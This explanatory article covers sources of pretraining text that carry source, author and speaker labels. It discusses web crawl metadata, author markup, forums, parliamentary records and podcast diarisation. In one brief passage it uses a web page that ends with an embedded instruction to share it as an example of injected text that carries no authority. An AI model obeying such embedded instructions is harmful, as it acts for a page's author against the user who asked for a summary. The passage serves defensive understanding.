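# Where pretraining data labelled by speaker and source could come from

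## What speaker and source labels are, and why most training text lacks them

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given stretch of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Most pretraining text comes from web pages, and by the time it is used for training, it has usually lost the page's address, the writer's name and the marks that separated one person's words from another's.

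Labels for source, author and speaker would restore that information. They might let models train on less data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained with each page's web domain placed before its text matched an ordinary model's average benchmark score with a third less data. Labels might also help trace what a model knows back to the documents it learned from. A model that could tell whose words it was reading might weigh a ministry's statement differently from a stranger's, or ignore an instruction that merely appears inside a web page.

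### Predicting the next token

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The ministry closed the bridge on Monday." Given the words up to "on", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes the loss, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is one bit if "Monday" had a probability of one half, and three bits if it had a probability of one eighth. The program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss and moves to the next position. *FineWeb*, an open corpus built from 96 snapshots of the web, contains 15 trillion such positions (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*).

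This procedure separates text by origin only if the origin is part of what the model reads. A sentence that opens with "I'm going to" can continue in many ways, depending on who is speaking, to whom, where and when. *Large Human Language Models* (Soni, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) uses that example to argue that a model trained without author information treats many people's documents as the work of "a single universal author".

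### Four labels on one page

In an invented example, Dana Whitlock, a reporter at a news agency, writes about a bridge closure and quotes the transport minister, Peter Aune, as saying, "The bridge is safe." Newsrelay, a site that republishes agency articles, carries hers. Below the article, a reader with the username rivet77 comments, "I inspected that bridge for ten years and I would not drive over it."

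Who says that the bridge is safe? Newsrelay published the words, Whitlock wrote them down and Aune spoke them, so the answer depends on the kind of label:

- A **source label** marks where a document came from, such as a web domain or a named archive.
- An **author label** marks who wrote a document or post, by name or by pseudonymous identifier.
- A **speaker label** marks who produced each turn or span inside a document.
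- A **role label** gives a speaker's function (host, judge, moderator, user) and leaves out the identity.

| Passage | Source label | Author label | Speaker label | Role label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whitlock's account of the closure | Newsrelay | Dana Whitlock | Dana Whitlock | reporter |
| "The bridge is safe" | Newsrelay | Dana Whitlock | Peter Aune | minister |
| The reader's comment | Newsrelay | rivet77 | rivet77 | commenter |

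The source label is the same in every row, so it cannot distinguish the minister from the critic. It also doesn't show that someone chose which source to name, and the agency that first issued the article would have been an equally valid choice.

Newsrelay's server stores the name rivet77 with the comment when the reader posts it. The name is therefore a recorded label, meaning one stored when the text was produced or collected. If the username were missing, and a person or a model concluded from the wording that a bridge engineer wrote the comment, "bridge engineer" would be an inferred label. Recorded labels can be wrong from the start, for example, when several people share an account, a ghostwriter writes the minister's column, or a byline reads "Staff". Inferred labels can be wrong because whoever assigns them misreads the text.

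Even a correct label establishes only identity or function. Reliability is how often a source's claims agree with the rest of the evidence, which one has to estimate across many documents, and rivet77 may well be right about the bridge. Authority is a speaker's standing to give instructions that the model should follow. Aune can order drivers off the bridge, but if a user asks an assistant to summarise the page and his statement ends with "share this message with everyone you know", the assistant has no reason to start sharing it. Unlike a byline, the role tags in chat models, which separate the user's text from the developer's, do bear on authority.

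### From crawl to training text

When a crawler fetches the Newsrelay page, nearly all of this information is still there. Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has run since 2007, stores pages in WARC files, which hold the full HTML and metadata about the request. Whitlock's name is in the markup near the headline, and each comment has its own block with a username and a time.

The cleaning usually begins with the page's web address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus. Its pipeline checked each address against a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and scored the words in the address before processing the text. The pipeline therefore uses the source to decide whether to keep a page, but later removes every web address from the text itself.

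The next step, extraction, turns HTML into plain text and removes most of the labels. It is useful because HTML is full of menus, hidden elements and styling. On the test pages in *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), the raw code averaged about 44,600 tokens, against about 2,300 for the page's content as formatted text. But a byline looks a lot like a menu item. The extractor jusText, for instance, sorts blocks of a page by features such as length, link density and share of common function words, and "By Dana Whitlock" is a short block with hardly any function words.

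Which text survives extraction depends on the extractor. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, describe jusText as focused on full sentences, while trafilatura, the extractor behind FineWeb and RefinedWeb, is designed to capture comments as well. They ran the same crawl through three extractors and applied the same filters to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived under at least one extractor survived under more than one.

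Newer extractors use a small language model to judge each block, and they drop names by design. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on almost a million pages whose blocks a larger model had marked as "main" or "other". Their instructions keep the text of comments but put usernames, author names and publishing times under "other". A book's author may stay on a page about that book, as part of the subject. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens built with a similar extractor, and its benchmark also counts comments as content but excludes usernames and timestamps. Source labels are also removed in systems built for purposes other than training data. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025), from the advertising-technology firm TripleLift, lists the photo credit "SolStock via Getty Images" among its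 system's deletions, with "Source" as the reason.

Better extraction can therefore make the missing labels a bigger problem. On pages of conversation, Liu and colleagues report an F1 score of about 0.85 for their extractor and 0.58 for trafilatura. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a tool recovers more of the wanted text and lets through less of everything else. The new extractor recovers far more of what people wrote to each other, but keeping their usernames would lower its score because the reference text leaves them out.

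After extraction, the Newsrelay page might read:

> The ministry closed the bridge on Monday and reopened it on Wednesday. "The bridge is safe," said the transport minister, Peter Aune.
>
> I inspected that bridge for ten years and I would not drive over it.

Anyone would take the last paragraph for Whitlock's own. The boundary between article and comment has become an ordinary paragraph break.

Filters then remove whole pages or single lines. The pipelines for RefinedWeb and FineWeb discard a page if a language classifier gives it a score below 0.65. C4, one of the first large web corpora for language models, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, which would remove most bylines, usernames and dates still in the text. Penedo and colleagues tested this rule for FineWeb but rejected it because it removed around 30% of all tokens. One of the rules they used instead removes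 any document in which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. A forum thread that puts the username and the date on separate lines above each one-line post is almost exactly at that limit, so keeping the labels could cause the filter to remove the whole thread.

The last large step is deduplication, which matters especially for syndicated news. FineWeb's method breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 hashes, or short fingerprints, from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight hashes agree in any one group. If *s* is the share of five-word runs they have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% at *s* = 0.75 and more than 99.9% at *s* = 0.9. The program keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates. If forty sites ran Whitlock's article in the same snapshot, the surviving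 copy might come from any of them, and its source label would correctly name that site, which may not be the one that published the article first.

The RefinedWeb pipeline removes nearly 90% of the crawled documents. For those that remain, the URL is the easiest label to restore because many corpora store it in a field beside the text, which is how Gao and colleagues could use it. Restoring a username that the extractor dropped requires going back to the crawl file and parsing the page again.

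### When a label helps prediction

Some of this loss does no harm. Had Whitlock written "Peter Aune, the transport minister, said:" ahead of the quotation, a speaker label reading "Peter Aune" would have repeated what the model had just read. A label helps prediction only by what it adds to the text already read. Information theory has an exact measure for this, the conditional mutual information:

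I(next token; label | preceding text) = H(next token | preceding text) − H(next token | preceding text, label)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the next token when the predictor has only the preceding text. The second is the uncertainty when the predictor also has the label. Their difference, I, is never negative, and for a perfect predictor it equals the average amount by which the label reduces the training loss, −log₂ *p*.

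A source label can add a great deal of information, as two documents from Gao and colleagues show. One is a meme, "Tim doesn't cook anymore", and the other is a biography that begins "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple". Suppose that half the documents in a corpus that open with "Tim" are copies of the meme from a joke site, and half are copies of the biography from an encyclopedia. The word after "Tim" is then equally likely to be "doesn't" or "Cook", which is one bit of uncertainty. A source label removes all of it, so I is one bit. When Aune's name comes before the quotation, I is zero, because the preceding text already determines the label. In Whitlock's actual sentence, the name comes after the quotation, so a speaker label in front of the quotation would help predict the minister's first words.

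A label can reduce the number of bits needed to predict a whole document by no more than the label's own entropy, which is low for source labels. If a corpus drew equally on a million domains, naming the domain would supply about 20 bits. The ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model that Gao and colleagues trained had a perplexity of 13.2 on held-out text, so its uncertainty at each token was about that of a choice among 13 equally likely tokens, or 3.7 bits. A thousand tokens would therefore take about 3,700 bits, and the domain could save at most about half of one per cent of them. Most of the saving would probably come near the beginning, before the text has made its origin obvious. Speaker labels could save more, because a thread with forty posts needs one for each post.

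*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested the principle on artificial languages in which the full label recorded five two-way choices of grammar, or five bits. Training with labels lowered the average prediction loss only when the model was also given the label at test time.

The formula describes a perfect predictor. A real model that is still learning may benefit from a label that only states what the preceding text implies, because the model doesn't have to infer it. The usefulness of an inferred label also depends on how much of the text was used to infer it. A label inferred from the preceding text alone has a conditional mutual information of zero, however accurate it is. A topic label that a classifier assigns after reading the entire article can make the first sentence easier to predict, because it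 contains information about the sentences that follow. Nobody could supply that label for a half-written article.

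## Labels already in the crawl: web addresses, dates and author markup

The cleaned text of the Newsrelay page no longer has its labels, but the crawl archive still holds the page as the server sent it. Anyone who goes back to the archive can read the address and fetch date, and can often recover the author's name from the page's code.

### What a crawl record contains

*Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) reproduces the record of a page from a radio station in Orlando. The crawler wrote the first lines, which give the address it requested, the time to the second, the server's IP address and a hash of the content. The HTTP headers, which a server sends before every page, come next. They give the server software, the type of content and the time on the server's clock. The rest of the record is the raw HTML.

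The domain is the hardest label in the crawl to fake, although it is coarse. The publisher controls the headers and the HTML and can put any name into them, whereas the crawler itself records the address it fetched the page from. A site can register a domain that resembles a newspaper's, but it can't easily get the crawler to record the newspaper's own domain.

The fetch time is just as reliable, but it only shows that the text existed by then. An article from 2009 that the crawler fetched in August 2026 gets a 2026 date. The publication date, if there is one, is in the HTML, and a publisher can update it without changing the article's text.

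Besides the full WARC files, Common Crawl distributes WAT files, which hold the headers, title, meta tags and links, and WET files, which hold plain text with the address and fetch time. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, with compressed sizes of 84.78 TiB for the WARC files, 13.92 TiB for WAT and 5.84 TiB for WET. A team that only wants meta tags can use the WAT files, which are about a sixth the size of the WARC files. Embedded author data and forum posts require the WARC files, which are about fifteen times the size of the WET files.

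Even those files are incomplete for very long pages. The crawler cut pages off at 1 MiB until March 2025, when the limit rose to 5 MiB. A long forum thread would usually be missing its latest posts and their usernames.

Open corpora keep the metadata recorded by the crawler but discard the metadata supplied by the publisher. The table covers FineWeb, DCLM (the corpus used in Gao and colleagues' main experiments) and Essential-Web, a corpus of 24 trillion tokens that Essential AI released in 2025.

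| Corpus | Fields kept beside the text |
| --- | --- |
| FineWeb | Web address, fetch date, crawl snapshot, record identifier, path of the crawl file |
| DCLM | Web address and the crawler's lines from the WARC record |
| Essential-Web | Web address, domain, crawl snapshot, and topic and quality labels from a classifier |

None of them has an author field or keeps the HTML. But FineWeb and DCLM both keep the identifier of the original record, so researchers can recover the HTML by looking up that record in the archive. They don't need to fetch the page again, since it may have changed or disappeared.

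### A few domains supply most of the text

Practically every document has a domain label, but documents are spread very unevenly across domains. In DCLM, Gao and colleagues found that the largest 0.2% of domains, each with more than roughly 1,000 documents, supply 41.6% of the data. The largest 2%, each with more than about 100 documents, supply 65.1%. The other 98% supply the remaining 34.9%, so the average domain in the top 0.2% contributes nearly 600 times as much as the average domain in the bottom 98%.

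Improving the labels for a large part of the corpus would therefore take fairly little work. The August 2026 crawl covers 33.1 million registered domains, and 0.2% of those would be about 66,000. A program could sort them into newspapers, shops, forums and so on, and people could check the largest by hand.

The reliability of rare sources is harder to learn. A county water authority's site may be the best source on local water quality but have only forty pages in the corpus. If someone checked 20 of its factual claims and found 16 correct, the 95% confidence interval for its reliability would run from about 58% to 92%. With 2,000 claims and the same success rate, it would run from about 78% to 82%. A model doesn't learn by computing confidence intervals, but it faces the same shortage of evidence. In a training run that sampled one document in twenty, the authority's label would appear about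 twice.

Keeping the small domains and adding a broader label, such as "local government", is probably better than replacing them all with "unknown". Gao and colleagues tried that replacement in one test, and their model did slightly worse. With the broader label, what a model learns from thousands of other local authorities could carry over to this one.

### How a page names its author

Search companies launched Schema.org in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages. Its reference page defines the property *author* as "the author of this content or rating". Publishers can write the property in JSON-LD, a block of nested names and values that the browser does not display. They can also use Microdata, an older format that attaches the same properties to visible parts of the page.

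An invented and shortened version of Newsrelay's code might look like this, leaving out the line that identifies the vocabulary:

```html
<meta name="author" content="admin">
<script type="application/ld+json">
{
  "@type": "NewsArticle",
  "datePublished": "2026-05-06",
  "author": {
    "@type": "Person",
    "name": "Dana Whitlock",
    "url": "/authors/dana-whitlock"
  },
  "comment": {
    "@type": "Comment",
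    "author": {"@type": "Person", "name": "rivet77"},
    "text": "I inspected that bridge for ten years and I would not drive over it."
  }
}
</script>
```

A program that extracts labels first has to find the object that describes the article, because the same page may also have objects for the site, the menu and a list of recommended stories. It then reads the author field, which may contain a person, an organisation, a plain string or a list. If there is a link to an author page, the program keeps it as an identifier, since two reporters can have the same name. Google added that link to its recommended properties for articles in 2021, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Author Markup To Article Structured Data Recommended Properties* (2021) quotes its reason, to help "disambiguate the correct author". Finally, the program searches the cleaned text for the words of the comment,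 so that it can put the boundary back. The result would be:

```text
source: newsrelay.example
published: 2026-05-06
author: Dana Whitlock (/authors/dana-whitlock)
author of last paragraph: rivet77
```

The minister's quotation still has no speaker label, because nothing in this code attributes it. The meta tag at the top also gives a different author, "Admin", which is presumably the account that uploaded the article. The program therefore needs a rule for choosing the article's own author field over a tag for the whole page.

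Other meta tags can name the author when a page has no JSON-LD. HTTP Archive's *Structured data* (2024), part of a yearly survey of how websites are built, reports the paired tags twitter:label1 and twitter:data1 on 13.36% of mobile pages. On many WordPress blogs the pair contains "Written by" and a name, but a shop can use it for a price, so the percentage is only an upper limit on the share of pages where it names an author.

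If the page's code doesn't name an author, a program can look for a visible byline, either a short line near the headline that starts with "By" or an element that the site's designer named "byline". The publisher recorded the name, but the program has to infer what the line is for, and it can mistake a phrase like "By popular demand" for a byline.

Forum posts are often easier to parse than articles because forum software builds every post from one template, with a container for the username, a link to the profile, the time and the message. A parser written for one forum package should work on most sites that run it, though a change of theme may break it. Some question-and-answer sites also mark up each contribution in Schema.org terms. *The Web Data Commons Schema.org Data Set Series* (Brinkmann, Primpeli and Bizer, 2023) reports 47 million questions and 52 million answers marked this way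 in a 2022 crawl, from about 200,000 sites. Microformats2, an alternative convention for blog posts and personal identity, is much rarer. HTTP Archive found its tags on 0.22% of mobile pages and 0.15% of desktop pages.

A crawler that doesn't run a page's scripts misses little of the markup. HTTP Archive (2025) found that scripts add structured data on only 2% of the pages it crawled. Scripts affect the text more, changing the word count of the median home page by 16% on mobile and 18% on desktop. If a script loads the comments, the archived HTML may contain neither the comments nor their authors.

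### How many pages have markup, and how many name an author

The Web Data Commons project at the University of Mannheim extracts structured data from Common Crawl. For the October 2024 crawl, Brinkmann (2025) reports structured data of any kind on 51.25% of 2.4 billion pages, up from 5.7% in 2010. About 11.5 million sites used JSON-LD and 7.6 million used Microdata. W3Techs' *Usage of JSON-LD as structured data format* (2026) reports JSON-LD alone on 55.0% of websites in August 2026.

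Most of this markup was written for purposes other than recording authorship. The most common types on home pages in HTTP Archive's 2025 survey describe the website and its search box. Surveys also define "structured data" differently. HTTP Archive's 2024 chapter reports a format called RDFa on 66% of pages because it counts the tags that control link previews on social media, while Web Data Commons found RDFa on only 400,000 sites.

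The best figure for author markup comes from Google's index. *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026), published in June, introduced monthly counts of how many domains use each term. According to PPC Land (2026), "author" was one of 31 properties, out of 4,587, that appeared on more than 10 million domains in the first release. The type BlogPosting was on 1 to 10 million domains and NewsArticle on 100,000 to 1 million. In July, the reference page for *creator*, a property with the same meaning, gave its usage as 1 to 10 million domains.

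These are counts of domains, so they can't be converted into a share of pages. Schema.org's *About Usage Statistics* explains that a site counts once even if it uses a term on 100 pages. A site that names the author of only one of its posts therefore counts the same as a newspaper that names the author of every article. The property also covers ratings, so a shop with signed customer reviews counts too. Dividing 10 million by Common Crawl's 33.1 million domains doesn't help either, because the 10 million comes from Google's index, which is a different collection of sites.

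| Measure | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pages with any structured data, October 2024 | 51.25% | Brinkmann |
| Websites with any structured data, October 2024 | 44.12% | Brinkmann |
| Home pages with any structured data, 2025 | 50% | HTTP Archive |
| Inner pages with JSON-LD, 2025 | 37% mobile, 39% desktop | HTTP Archive |
| Domains using "author" at least once, May 2026 | More than 10 million | PPC Land |
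| Pages whose markup names an author | Not known | |

I wouldn't put much weight on the low figures for article types when estimating the last row. HTTP Archive's 2024 chapter reports BlogPosting in JSON-LD on 1.40% of pages, Article in JSON-LD on 0.18% and Article in Microdata on 1.77%, which would suggest a few per cent at most. But the same chapter reports the WebSite type on 12.73% of mobile pages, while the 2025 survey reports it on 35% of mobile home pages for the same year, so the two evidently count differently.

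The 2022 data from Mannheim contain 144 million BlogPosting entries from a crawl of around 3 billion pages, so at most about 5% of pages had one. This leaves out pages marked as Article or NewsArticle, and an entry may have no author. The 932 million Person entries in the same data are no better a guide to how many pages name their author, because a person on a page may be a reviewer, an employee or the subject of the article.

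The share of pages whose markup names the author of an article or post could be calculated from Web Data Commons, which publishes each piece of markup as four items: the thing described, the property, its value and the address of the page. One would select the entries with the property "author", keep those attached to an article or post, count the distinct page addresses and divide by the total of 2.4 billion pages. The October 2024 release is a 1.4 TB download, which is small by the standards of pretraining. Brinkmann and colleagues published similar tables for products, job postings and events. In their tables, 99% of sites with product markup gave the product's name, but only 12% gave its category, so counting the pages that mark up an article or post would not show how many name its author.

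Large newsrooms seem to handle author markup well. *How the Top 50 US News Sites Handle Their Own JSON-LD* examines one article from each of 50 sites. Mother Jones was the only one with no JSON-LD, and Fox News had JSON-LD that named no author. One article per site is a small sample, and these sites have staff to maintain their markup.

### Labels that are too broad, duplicated or false

On a blogging platform, a domain label puts millions of writers under one name. The full address often separates them, because many platforms put the username in the path or in front of the domain. The August 2026 crawl has 40.2 million hosts (full names such as en.wikipedia.org) but 33.1 million registered domains, so labelling by host already separates some of these writers. But splitting every address this way would break up sites whose subdomains all belong to one organisation, so the largest platforms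 need their own rules. Writing those rules is practical because so few domains supply so much of the text.

Syndicated articles have the opposite problem, because one text has many source labels and random deduplication keeps only one of them. A better pipeline would save the domains of all the copies before deleting any. It could also read the canonical tag, which indicates to search engines the address of a page's main version. In 2025, HTTP Archive found the tag on 67% of mobile pages and 68% of desktop pages. The tag pointed to a different address on 9% of mobile pages and 7% of desktop pages. Many of those tags may point elsewhere on the same site, so the figures don't show how often republished articles credit the original. If Newsrelay's tag pointed to the agency, the label could name the agency as the origin and Newsrelay as the republisher.

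Many web pages list their author as "admin". If a pipeline identified authors by name alone, it would treat thousands of unrelated people as one writer. Combining the name with the domain prevents this, and the pipeline can use a short list of generic names ("admin", "staff", "editor") to decide when to treat the author as unknown. Matching one writer across sites is harder. The Schema.org property sameAs links a person or organisation to profiles elsewhere, but HTTP Archive found such links to Wikidata on only 0.17% of pages in 2024 and to LinkedIn on 1.11%.

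Some author names are deliberately false. Search engines use markup to decide how to display a result, which gives publishers a reason to write whatever the search engine rewards. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the properties sites use most are largely the ones Google requires for its special displays. They also cite a study by Alrashed and others in which 61% of the hosts that used dataset markup were not describing datasets. The error rate for authors could be much lower, since blogging software can fill in the name from the writer's account. But in November 2023 Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews under the names of people who did not exist, with AI-generated portraits.

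A pipeline can catch some of this by comparing the markup with the visible byline, or by checking whether the author has a page and a history of articles. Two-way links are stronger evidence. The social network Mastodon, for example, verifies a website on a user's profile only if the site links back to the profile with a link marked rel=me. A check like this would catch a false byline that uses a real journalist's name, because the journalist's profile would not link to the site, but it would miss an invented journalist with an invented profile.

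Posts merged during extraction are easier to repair than false names if the HTML is still available. A program can find each post's container and run the text extractor on it separately. It can then restore the username, or use a neutral label such as "poster 3" if the name is missing or shouldn't be kept. Neutral labels still show which posts in a thread came from the same person. If the program searches for the posts only after extraction, short replies are hard to locate because a reply such as "thanks" may occur twenty times on the page.

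Labels can also be forged inside the text. Gao and colleagues used a plain line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" as the label. Any page could open with the same line, and the model's input would then contain two labels that look alike. The usual protection is a reserved token that only the pipeline can insert.

### Signed provenance

Digital signatures could make some of these labels much harder to forge. Content Credentials, based on a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attach a signed record to a file. The publisher's software records details such as who issued the file and when, computes a hash of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then check the signature against the publisher's certificate and recompute the hash, which will no longer match if someone has altered the content.

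If the signed record stayed with a syndicated article, a copy on Newsrelay could prove that the agency issued those exact words, which neither the crawl record nor the markup can do. The record would not prove that Whitlock wrote them, because the agency could sign an article with a false byline.

Very little web text has such a signature. The system developed around photographs, video and audio, whose files can contain the signed record. Text loses the record whenever someone copies and pastes it. The surveys of JSON-LD and Microdata do not count signed articles, so they give no comparable percentage. Text extraction can also change the hash, even if it only removes a menu or changes the spacing. A corpus builder would therefore have to verify the signature on the original page before cleaning it, and store the verified publisher as a field beside the domain.

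## Archives and transcripts that record who wrote or spoke

Web text loses its labels because text extraction discards names as clutter. Some collections record names by design. An official record of parliament has to show which member spoke, and forum software stores an account with every post. These recorded labels also mark where one person's words end and the next person's begin.

### Forums, code review and mailing lists

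Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, is the largest openly licensed example. Its data dumps store a user identifier with each question, answer and comment. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) draws about 22.4 billion tokens from these dumps for an 8-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text. Each document combines a question, its answers and all the comments, with the accepted answer first and the others in order of votes. This order keeps some evidence of which answers people found useful, but an answer saying "as the other reply explains" may now come before the reply it refers to. A username would help a reader connect the two.

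Stack Exchange stopped publishing its data dumps to the Internet Archive in July 2024. Users now have to log in and download the data for each site separately, and sites that have closed are not included. The new dumps also lack many questions that earlier ones contained, so Kandpal and colleagues filled the gaps from the last official release.

Their corpus contains another 10.1 billion tokens of discussion from GitHub, where programmers report bugs and review each other's proposed changes to code. The text comes from a public archive of GitHub events since 2011, which records the account responsible for each event. The archive doesn't include later edits, so every comment appears as its author first posted it.

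Chat logs are even harder to follow without author labels. The Common Pile includes about 1.3 billion tokens from the Ubuntu project's chat channels, with one document for each channel and day. Several conversations often run through a channel at once, so the answer to a question may come after messages about something else. The nickname at the start of each line is often the only way to tell the conversations apart.

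Many software projects, including the Linux kernel, keep public archives of their mailing lists. An archived email has a sender, a date and usually the identifier of the message it answers. But people often quote the earlier message in their reply, so the sender's name is wrong for part of the text. A program has to find the quoted lines, which usually start with ">", and either delete them or label them with the name of the person who wrote them.

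The large social networks Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) began charging for large-scale access to their data in 2023, so researchers mostly work with older copies.

A small part of the Common Pile, about 80 million tokens, already has author labels in the text. For openly licensed news sites and the recipe site Foodista, Kandpal and colleagues extracted the author's name and put it at the beginning of each article.

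### Parliaments and courts

Parliamentary records have the most complete speaker labels of any large public source. The British one, Hansard, contributes about 2.4 billion tokens to the Common Pile and covers the House of Commons from 1918. Each document is a whole sitting, with an average length of about 50,000 tokens. Training programs usually cut documents of that length into pieces, and a list of members at the top would end up in only one of them, so the speaker's name has to appear at every turn.

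ParlaMint contains more than 1.2 billion words from 29 European national and regional parliaments in a common format, mostly from 2015 to mid-2022. *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2026) uses over 8 million speeches from 28 of these parliaments. *SpeakGer* (Lange and Jentsch, 2024) contains 10.8 million speeches from the German federal parliament and the 16 state parliaments, with each speaker's party, age and constituency.

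New records are still easy to obtain. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) uses 1.51 million turns from the official records of 33 parliaments between 2023 and April 2026. Its compilers had to combine web pages, Hansard-style transcripts and PDF files, and they looked up which party each speaker belonged to on the date of the speech. Labels for office also need to match that date, since a minister may be an ordinary member a year later.

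Official records aren't exact transcripts. Hansard's editors leave out repetitions and correct obvious mistakes. In *The Bundesrat corpus* (2026), which covers Germany's chamber of state governments from 1949 to July 2026, 6,072 of the 53,362 contributions were handed in on paper and never spoken. Most names in the corpus are surnames only, so a separate field identifies the person. An aide may also have written a member's speech, so the name that correctly labels the speaker may be wrong as an author label.

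Court records include decisions and judges' opinions, which need author labels, and transcripts of hearings, which need speaker labels. The Common Pile has about 19.4 billion tokens of US case law, which consists of decisions and opinions, usually with the judge's name near the top. US Supreme Court transcripts have named the justice who asks each question since the term that began in October 2004. Earlier transcripts put "QUESTION" before anything a justice said, which labels the role but not the speaker. Trial transcripts use similar conventions, such as "THE COURT" for the judge, but people usually have to order and pay for them.

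### Interviews, plays and subtitles

Published interviews normally have a name or initial before each turn, but most interviews exist only as audio. Litterer, Jurgens and Card transcribed 1.1 million podcast episodes, totalling 6.6 billion words, for *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024). *The Spotify Podcast Dataset* (Clifton, Pappu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier collection of about 50,000 hours, which is closed to new users.

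Plays and screenplays put a name before every speech, but the name belongs to a character. Othello and Iago have different speaker labels but the same author label, Shakespeare. Drama is therefore a good source for teaching a model that one writer can produce several voices, but a poor one for teaching it how reliable a real person is. Older plays are in the public domain, but most screenplays and fan transcripts of films and television are not. Kandpal and colleagues removed wikis that seemed to consist largely of transcripts or song lyrics because their open licences were probably invalid.

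Subtitles are plentiful but rarely name the speaker. The files on OpenSubtitles, a large subtitle-sharing site, consist of lines of text with start and end times. A dash sometimes marks a change of speaker, and subtitles for deaf viewers may name someone who is off screen. Anyone who has the script could add the speakers' names by matching its lines to the subtitles.

The table lists sizes after filtering. The sizes for the two podcast collections and ParlaMint are based on a ratio of four tokens to three words, which is probably too low for ParlaMint because most of its languages need more tokens per word than English.

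| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Type of label | Still obtainable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange | 22.4 | Author | Yes, site by site |
| US case law | 19.4 | Court, usually judge | Yes |
| GitHub discussions | 10.1 | Author | Yes |
| Structured Podcast Research Corpus | 8.8 | Voice or name, for some episodes | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| UK Hansard | 2.4 | Speaker, often office | Yes |
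| ParlaMint | 1.6 | Speaker, party, chair or member | Yes |
| Ubuntu chat | 1.3 | Author | Yes |
| Spotify podcasts | 0.8 | Voice | No |
| Mailing lists | No overall count | Author | Many public archives |
| Trial transcripts | No overall count | Role, often speaker | Mostly for a fee |
| Plays and screenplays | No overall count | Character | Older plays only |

Stack Exchange, GitHub, Ubuntu chat and Hansard together have about 36 billion tokens, about 0.25% of the 15 trillion in FineWeb. Repeating them can make their share of a training run much larger. Kandpal and colleagues repeated each one six times when they trained a model on a trillion tokens, so the four sources made up about 22% of its training data.

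### A corpus grouped by author

In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) built the Large Human Language Corpus for training on author labels. They assembled it from existing research datasets with more than 150,000 authors and used a subset of 117,656 authors to continue pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| Source | Authors | Documents (millions) | Tokens (millions) | Tokens per author |
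| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon reviews | 30,902 | 2.276 | 208.37 | 6,700 |
| Reddit | 28,229 | 1.482 | 177.15 | 6,300 |
| Twitter | 20,135 | 2.414 | 66.00 | 3,300 |
| Blogs | 19,525 | 0.322 | 91.99 | 4,700 |
| Stack Exchange | 15,440 | 0.564 | 83.69 | 5,400 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 3,425 | 0.005 | 262.21 | 76,600 |
| Total | 117,656 | 7.063 | 889.41 | 7,600 |

The team removed entries with missing data, duplicates, text in other languages and toxic text, standardised the formatting and anonymised the authors. The training text places each author's documents together without names, in date order where dates are known, with a special token between documents. A model can therefore learn that the same person wrote a series of posts, but not who that person is.

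The sequences were up to 8,192 tokens long, enough to fit everything by a typical reviewer or Reddit user but not a novelist's work. Book authors are 3% of the people in the subset but supply 29% of the tokens, and most of them died long ago.

The whole subset is about 0.006% of the size of FineWeb, but much more text with known authors exists. Stack Exchange alone has 25 times as many tokens as the subset, which includes only 84 million tokens from Stack Exchange.

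### From a recording to named speakers

A recording contains the speakers' voices but no labels, so a program has to infer who spoke each word. Litterer and colleagues did this for podcasts. They started from a public directory of over 4 million shows and downloaded 1.3 million English-language episodes from May and June 2020.

The team transcribed the audio with Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. They used a small version with 74 million parameters to save computing time. Transcribing 650,000 hours of audio took about 220,000 processor hours. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times during silence or music, so the team deleted any episode in which a single four-word sequence made up more than 5% of all four-word sequences. This removed about 11% of the episodes and left 1.1 million.

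Suppose one of them is an interview in which Dana Whitlock, the reporter from the Newsrelay example, asks the transport minister, Peter Aune, about the bridge. The transcript might read "Is the bridge safe? The bridge is safe," with nothing to show that two people spoke.

The next step is diarisation, which splits a recording into turns and groups the turns that share a voice. The team used pyannote, an open-source program that divides the audio into short overlapping chunks and finds where someone is speaking. It then converts each stretch of speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents how the voice sounds, and groups similar embeddings. Each group gets a generic label such as "speaker 1".

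The timestamps connect these groups to the transcript, so each word gets the label of the voice speaking at that moment. When two people spoke at once, the team assigned the words to whoever had started first. Diarising 220,000 hours of audio took about 22,000 GPU-hours, so the team processed only 370,000 randomly chosen episodes.

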